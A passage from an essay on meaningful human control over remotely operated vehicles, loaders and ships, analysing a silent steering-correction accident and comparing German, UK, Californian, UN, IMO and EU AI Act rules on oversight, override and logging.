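Logs from ordinary days could also show how much control operators have before anyone gets hurt. Researchers have tried to make the two conditions checkable. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, did this with tracking, for cars that can switch between a human driver and an automated system. According to *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), their approach distinguishes moral, strategic, tactical and operational reasons. The loader's operator wanted to avoid injuring anyone (moral), move gravel (strategic), pass the man on the left (tactical) and steer 20 degrees (operational). The loader's software defeated even her moral reason, whereas a surgeon's tremor filter changes only the fine movements.

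*Meaningful human control* (2021), by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, proposes four properties that designers can work towards:

- The system has clear limits, moral as well as technical, on where and how it may operate.
- The people and the software have compatible pictures of each other and of the situation.
- The people have both the ability and the authority to control the outcome.
- Every action leads back to someone who is aware of their responsibility.

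In the loader case, the operator and the software did not have compatible pictures of the situation. The operator knew about the man but not the filter, while the software had detected the pallets but not the man.

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people in a driving simulator study questions based on parts of the last three properties. In every automated trial, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had not detected him. Drivers reacted faster with haptic shared control than with traded control.

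The researchers also found that the harder the driver and the software pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car had understood her intentions. This was the only one of 15 predicted links between behaviour and ratings that the study confirmed. Drivers who reacted later tended to feel more in control, the opposite of the prediction. George and colleagues point out that drivers who felt understood were mistaken, because the car followed a fixed path and never adapted to anyone. They treat their results as preliminary because the participants were few and similar to each other.

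The ratings therefore can't show whether a system is under meaningful human control, but the measure of conflict could be useful. For the loader, conflict could be measured as the difference between the turn the operator commanded and the turn the machine executed, which was 12 degrees in the accident. If the employer had added up these differences each month, it might have found that the filter often reduced left turns near the pallets, and that the two complaints were unrelated to the connection.

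### Was the stop button enough?

The operator probably could not have stopped the loader in time, although her employer might argue that she was in control all along because she had a stop button. One second after the turn began, the loader was only about 15 cm off the path she had commanded. After two seconds it was about 60 cm off, which she could see a quarter of a second later. If she took one second to react and her signal took another quarter of a second to arrive, the loader would start to brake 3.5 seconds after the turn began, half a second after it hit the man.

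Someone who can always intervene may therefore still be unable to prevent the harm that matters. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven likewise argue that being "in the loop" is not enough, because a person may lack the information or options she needs, or may not understand what the system can do. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a proposal for military robots, says that control need not be as direct as teleoperation, but that the human needs adequate awareness, room to decide and the capacity to intervene. The loader's operator lacked that awareness even while steering by hand.

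People may not take limits on an operator's choices into account when they assign responsibility. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people oversee a simulated drone through ten critical situations, each with six possible actions. An AI system either left all six available or cut the choice to four, two or one. Participants' judgements of how responsible the AI and its developer were did not change, even when the system left them only one action.

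However, the stop button would have been useful if the operator's screen had shown the reduced turn as soon as it began. The message would have reached her after a quarter of a second, and with the same reaction time and delay, the loader would have started to brake after 1.5 seconds. It would still have been 3 metres from the man, and at that speed a loader can stop in about one metre. Because her screen did not show the reduced turn, she lost the control that the button was meant to give her. An investigator should ask when she could first have known that something was wrong, as well as whether she had a way to stop the machine.

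### When disobeying her serves her reasons

A harder objection is that software may serve the operator better by overriding her. Suppose the man is on the left, next to the pallets, and this time the software has detected him but the operator has not. She steers 20 degrees left, the software reduces the turn, and the loader misses him. She cares much more about not injuring anyone than about the exact angle of her turn, so reducing the turn served her reasons better than following her command would have.

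An automated system can override the operator and still be under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention the collision-avoidance systems on airliners, which pilots normally defer to in split-second emergencies. Pilots can still overrule the system, for example if the pilot of the other aircraft is obviously not following its instructions.

But a good result does not prove that the software was tracking her reasons. If it never detected the man and only avoided the pallets beside him, it missed him by luck, much as the wolf classifier was right because of the snow. The same software would hit him if he were at the drain.

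If the filter prevents 20 injuries for every one it causes, most operators would presumably want it, and the employer would be right to keep it on. But the people who decided that the benefit was worth the risk should answer for any injury it causes, and the filter's good overall record is no reason to blame the operator.

The operator also has to know about the filter before it can count as her own. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is responsible for the result because she knew what she was relying on. A surgeon can accept a tremor filter in the same way, but the loader's operator could not accept a filter nobody had told her about. If her employer tells her about it but does not let her switch it off, the decision to rely on it is still mainly the employer's, and so is the responsibility for its mistakes.

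## What does the law require?

German law treats a person who steers a vehicle remotely on a public road as its driver, so the loader's operator would have been the driver if the loader had been a delivery van on such a road. Other rules assign that role to someone else or don't specify who the driver is. Most of them concern vehicles that drive themselves and cover remote operators only briefly.

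### What is in force in late 2026

Germany has the most detailed rules on remote driving. The transport ministry's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesministerium für Verkehr, 2025) took effect on 1 December 2025 and expires at the end of November 2030. It allows remote driving at up to 80 km/h in approved vehicles and areas, if the operator and control station are in Germany.

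The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is law, but much of it depends on further regulations. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the whole scheme in place in the second half of 2027. The Act deals with self-driving vehicles and did not create the licence for remote driving that the Law Commission of England and Wales had proposed in separate advice in 2023. Under that proposal, companies would need the licence to drive vehicles remotely, beyond the operator's line of sight and without a safety driver aboard, and nobody could do so from abroad.

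California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, according to the state Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) statement *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The definitions discussed below come from the January draft, California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), which was the second and final set of changes the department put out for comment, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. A separate state bill would add duties concerning remote assistants, remote drivers and manual override systems, with civil penalties for violations. It was before a Senate committee in April, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026).

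No federal standard in the United States sets a latency limit or qualifications for remote operators. In March 2026, Senator Ed Markey's office announced that he would soon introduce a bill on where these operators may work, their connection latency, their qualifications and what companies must report. There is no sign that he had introduced it by early October. Another of his bills, the AV Safety Data Act, would extend the reporting of safety data. According to wtfvote.us' *AV Safety Data Act* (2026), he introduced it on 29 January, a few days before he began investigating remote assistance, and it went to the Senate's commerce committee. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that he also urged federal safety officials to investigate the companies.

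In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. They include Regulation No. 185, which sets uniform conditions for approving vehicles with these systems. The regulation is not yet binding. The UN received the text on 28 July (United Nations, 2026), and countries have six months from the official notice to object, so it cannot take effect before 2027. It will also leave out much of what matters for remote operation, because the UN working group left remote assistance and other topics for later, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*.

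### Who counts as the driver?

Under the German regulation, the remote operator is the driver for as long as she controls the vehicle or is required to control it. The second condition means she is still legally the driver if she lets go of the wheel during a handoff because she wrongly believes that someone else has taken over. She must be at least 21, have held a licence for the right class of vehicle for three years and work for the vehicle's keeper. She may drive only one vehicle at a time.

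As the driver, she is also liable under Germany's general traffic law for damages from an accident unless she can show that she was not at fault. The keeper's insurance has to cover her liability, but if software had reduced her turn without alerting her, she would still need evidence of that to show she was not at fault.

The Law Commission's advice would protect her better. It would hold a remote driver to the same standards as any other driver, but would not hold her responsible for problems beyond her control, such as a failed connection or faulty equipment. A filter she did not know about and could not switch off seems to be such a problem, though a court might disagree if the filter had worked as designed.

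Under the British Act, a self-driving vehicle may have a "user-in-charge", who sits in the vehicle ready to take over and is largely immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself. If it has none, a licensed company must detect and deal with problems during the journey. The Act does not count a vehicle as driving itself if somebody is monitoring it with a view to intervening immediately. A company therefore could not rely on a remote operator to brake in an emergency and still call the vehicle self-driving.

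California distinguishes remote drivers from remote assistants. A remote driver performs part or all of the driving task in real time, including steering and braking. A remote assistant gives information or advice when the vehicle cannot handle a situation, and may give the vehicle new goals, but does not drive. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that the adopted rules set licence and training standards for both.

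The school-bus question in Austin shows how hard this distinction can be to apply. An agent who tells a waiting car that a vehicle is not a school bus with active signals could count as driving remotely, because she has classified an object in real time and the January draft includes recognising and classifying objects in the driving task. She could also count as providing remote assistance, because she has given information to a vehicle that could not manage alone. The second reading is probably the intended one, since the draft's examples of remote driving are all ways of moving the vehicle. Even so, the draft does not clearly settle whether advice is a form of driving, which Waymo and Koopman dispute.

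The International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted a code for autonomous ships in May 2026. Under the code, the master has overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even when ashore, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*. The code also provides for remote operations centres, the rooms on land from which people supervise or steer ships. A country may designate such a centre as a location directly associated with the ship's bridge, according to Infomarine's *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever MASS Code*. If there are people on board, the master should be on board too.

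Under German law, a remote driver stops being the driver once she has properly handed over control, but a ship's master remains responsible whether a person or software is steering. The rule for ships makes clear who must answer for the ship, and it extends an old tradition that masters answer for what their crews do while the master sleeps. But the master risks becoming what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, blamed for decisions the software made before anyone ashore could respond.

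The code is voluntary for now. It came into force on 1 July 2026 and covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more (U.S. Coast Guard, 2026). Lloyd's Register expects a mandatory version in January 2032 (*MSC 111 Summary Report*).

### May the machine refuse?

Germany's Road Traffic Act comes closest to imposing a duty to refuse a remote instruction, rather than the country's regulation on remote driving. The Act has covered self-driving vehicles since 2021. It allows a "technical supervisor", who is not the vehicle's driver, to approve a manoeuvre remotely when the vehicle is stuck. The vehicle must check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies. If the manoeuvre would endanger people, the vehicle must not carry it out and must seek a minimal risk condition instead.

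This duty would stop a car from following a supervisor's route into a cyclist. It might not have helped in Austin, where the agent answered a factual question and the lane ahead was clear.

Germany's transport ministry requires remotely driven vehicles to intervene automatically in several situations, though they have no general duty to check the driver's commands. The vehicle must have an emergency braking system and, on motorways, a lane-keeping system. It must also detect a lost connection and bring itself to a safe stop. The control station must check that the operator is present and attentive. If she looks away, the station warns her, and if she does not react, the vehicle stops. As with the fighter jets, the software takes over when the person seems unable to act.

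Emergency braking might not have prevented Tesla's five crashes under remote control. The UN rules for emergency braking in cars focus on collisions with other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and a system can comply without recognising a metal fence or a dumpster. A vehicle could therefore meet the German regulation and still let its remote driver scrape a wall at walking pace.

The ship code focuses more on people overriding the automated system. According to Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships*, crew on board and ashore should be able to understand what the system reports, verify decisions it initiates, and intervene or override it if necessary. California's definition of a remote assistant refers to information and advice, which leaves room for the vehicle to reject them, but it does not require the vehicle to check them first.

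### What must the operator see, and can she stop the machine?

The German regulation limits latency to 200 ms. Unlike the figures that companies gave Senator Markey, this covers the whole delay, from the moment the camera captures an image until it appears on the operator's screen, plus the time her command takes to reach the steering or brakes. If the total is higher, she has to slow down until the vehicle covers no more ground during the delay than it would have covered in 200 ms at its original speed:

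adapted speed = current speed × 200 ms ÷ measured delay

At 50 km/h, a delay of 250 ms gives an adapted speed of 40 km/h. If the delay is still that long when the vehicle reaches 40 km/h, the system repeats the calculation from there and gives 32 km/h, then about 26, and so on. With a total delay of 500 ms, as in the earlier examples, the steps are 20, 8 and about 3 km/h. Taken literally, the rule allows a vehicle to drive through a short disturbance but brings it almost to a halt if the connection stays slow. Trautmannsheimer's simulator, which had a delay of 413 ms before any network delay was added, would have failed at once.

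The regulation also requires the screen to give the operator of an ordinary car or van a forward view 210 degrees wide. The screen must show the current delay, the vehicle's lane and trajectory, and its stopping distance, including the distance it covers during the delay. The station must play sounds from around the vehicle, which the operator cannot switch off. Both the operator and any passengers must have an emergency button that makes the vehicle bring itself to a safe stop.

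California sets no limit on latency. A company that wants to run vehicles without a driver aboard has to submit a safety case, a structured argument that its system is safe enough. Under the January draft, the safety case has to state the average and maximum latency of the link to remote assistants and how the company tested that its operations could cope with the delay. It must also describe what data the assistants receive and how that helps them understand the situation. This approach is more flexible than the German limit and makes sense for remote assistance, where nobody yet knows what delay is dangerous, but it works only if officials can recognise a weak argument.

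The UN regulation requires clear guidance to help users understand how the system works and its limits, according to FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*. This guidance might help the people in the vehicle, but a remote agent needs other information, such as how much the car will rely on her answer.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act approaches oversight more generally. Article 14 applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing the system must be able to:

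- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

The part about automation bias is unusual because it requires the designer to allow for an operator's overtrust, though it does not specify how. A one-paragraph warning in the manual might satisfy a lenient inspector, but an operator who sees one error every two days could easily forget it. Showing her the software's actual errors would probably do more to keep her from trusting it too much.

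These duties are not yet in force because an amendment to the Act, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products that already have their own safety laws. Products on the market before these dates will generally be exempt unless their makers change the design significantly.

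Article 14 will not apply directly to robotaxis or remotely driven cars. The Act leaves road vehicles, aircraft and marine equipment to their own legislation, although the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it updates those laws. Article 14 could apply to a surgical robot, which is a medical device, or to the loader in the gravel yard, which is machinery. It would apply only if AI performs a safety function in the product (or is itself the product) and the law requires an independent body to assess the product. The National Law Review also lists critical infrastructure among the stand-alone fields, which could include software that helps operators run an electricity grid from a distant control room.

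Even where Article 14 applies, it mainly covers people overruling machines and sets no rule for when a machine may overrule a person. A surgical robot that stops the surgeon's instrument at a protected boundary could comply if she can understand the limit and switch it off when she has reason to.

### What must the log contain?

The German regulation would have preserved the most important evidence from the loader accident. A vehicle has to store commands from outside as they were sent, so the log would show that the operator asked for 20 degrees. It also has to store the latency, the speed, the forward and sideways acceleration, the software version, and which safety systems were on and when they acted. For accidents, near misses and faults, the record runs from ten seconds before the event to ten seconds after. The data go immediately to Germany's motor transport authority, and others can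 obtain them to pursue or defend a legal claim, as an operator accused of steering too little presumably could.

The log would still lack some of what investigators need. The regulation does not list the executed steering angle, so an engineer would have to estimate it from the sideways acceleration. It also does not require the picture from the operator's screen, only the size, format, source, destination and time of information sent to the vehicle. The reason for a correction would appear only if the filter counted as a safety system, and even then the log might show that the filter acted but not which object the correction was meant to avoid.

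The regulation is also written for events that people would recognise as problems. If a filter reduces 40 turns in a shift and nothing goes wrong, it is unclear whether any of those reductions counts as such an event. An employer could then meet the legal minimum without keeping the data that would explain why operators complain of sluggish steering.

California's rules mainly cover what companies must report. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) lists collisions, certain system failures and vehicle immobilizations as reportable, depending on the type of permit. The California DMV also requires data on miles travelled, which makes it possible to calculate rates. The January draft defines an immobilization as a stop in a traffic lane that requires someone to retrieve the vehicle or drive it, in person or remotely. A stop apparently does not count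 if a remote assistant's advice gets the vehicle moving again. Officials would therefore learn little about how often the fleet depends on advice, the figure that all seven companies withheld from the senator.

A case like the one in Austin, with neither a crash nor an immobilization, could still be discovered in California if a police officer saw it. Since 1 July 2026, officers have been able to issue a notice for an alleged traffic violation by a self-driving vehicle, and Covington writes that the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours. The DMV can also demand information about risky behaviour. The manufacturer could then explain that the remote human had made the mistake, but someone would have to notice the violation first.

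The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and organisations that use them to keep the logs for at least six months. The Act does not list the operator's original command as one of those events. For the UN regulation, the working group has listed data storage as needing amendment or improvement, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### Silent corrections and unassisted skill

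None of these rules requires in general terms that an operator be told when software changes her command, or that anyone test how well she performs without its help. Some come fairly close:

| Rule | Closest duty to reveal a correction | Closest duty to test skill |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, remote driving | Show the vehicle's trajectory and warnings from assistance systems | Check each operator's competence regularly |
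| California | Describe the data that remote assistants receive | Describe the training of remote drivers and assistants |
| EU AI Act | Let people interpret, override and reverse the output | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training |
| IMO code | Let crew verify decisions that the system initiates | A country may consider seafarers' training standards for staff ashore |

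Germany comes closest to requiring that remote drivers be told when software corrects their commands, because it applies existing vehicle rules to the control station. The station's displays must meet the standards for the vehicle on which the remote-controlled version is based. UN rules on steering already require a visual signal when certain functions correct the steering, for example to stop a car from leaving its lane, so a remote driver should see a signal when one of these functions acts. But the signal need not show how far the software changed her command, and the trajectory on her screen shows only where the vehicle is going. A custom filter or a blend of two commands also might not count as one of these functions.

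Article 14 offers a good legal argument for more. An operator can hardly reverse a correction she does not know about, so a duty to let her reverse it seems to imply a duty to show it. The manufacturer could reply that the Act requires only what is appropriate and proportionate, and that a general explanation and an off switch are enough. That reply is convincing for a tremor filter but much weaker for a filter that cuts a turn from 20 degrees to 8, because the operator may have hit someone before she thinks of the off switch.

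The German regulation requires the keeper to check regularly that each operator drives competently, by accompanying or recording her trips or by testing her in a simulator. The keeper may not let an operator drive if she is not competent. However, the regulation does not say how often to check, what score she needs or whether the assistance must be off. A company could therefore pass an operator who drives well only because software keeps correcting her. It could also measure her unassisted skill at little extra cost by switching the assistance off for part of a simulator test.

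The regulation may produce some of the missing evidence on long-term effects. Every keeper must fund an independent scientific evaluation covering the effects of remote driving on both the operator and traffic. Interim reports are due annually from the start of the evaluation, and the final report is due 36 months after the vehicle's registration, which means December 2028 at the earliest. The regulation does not specify which effects on the operator to measure, so the researchers will have to decide whether to include skill, trust and sense of control.
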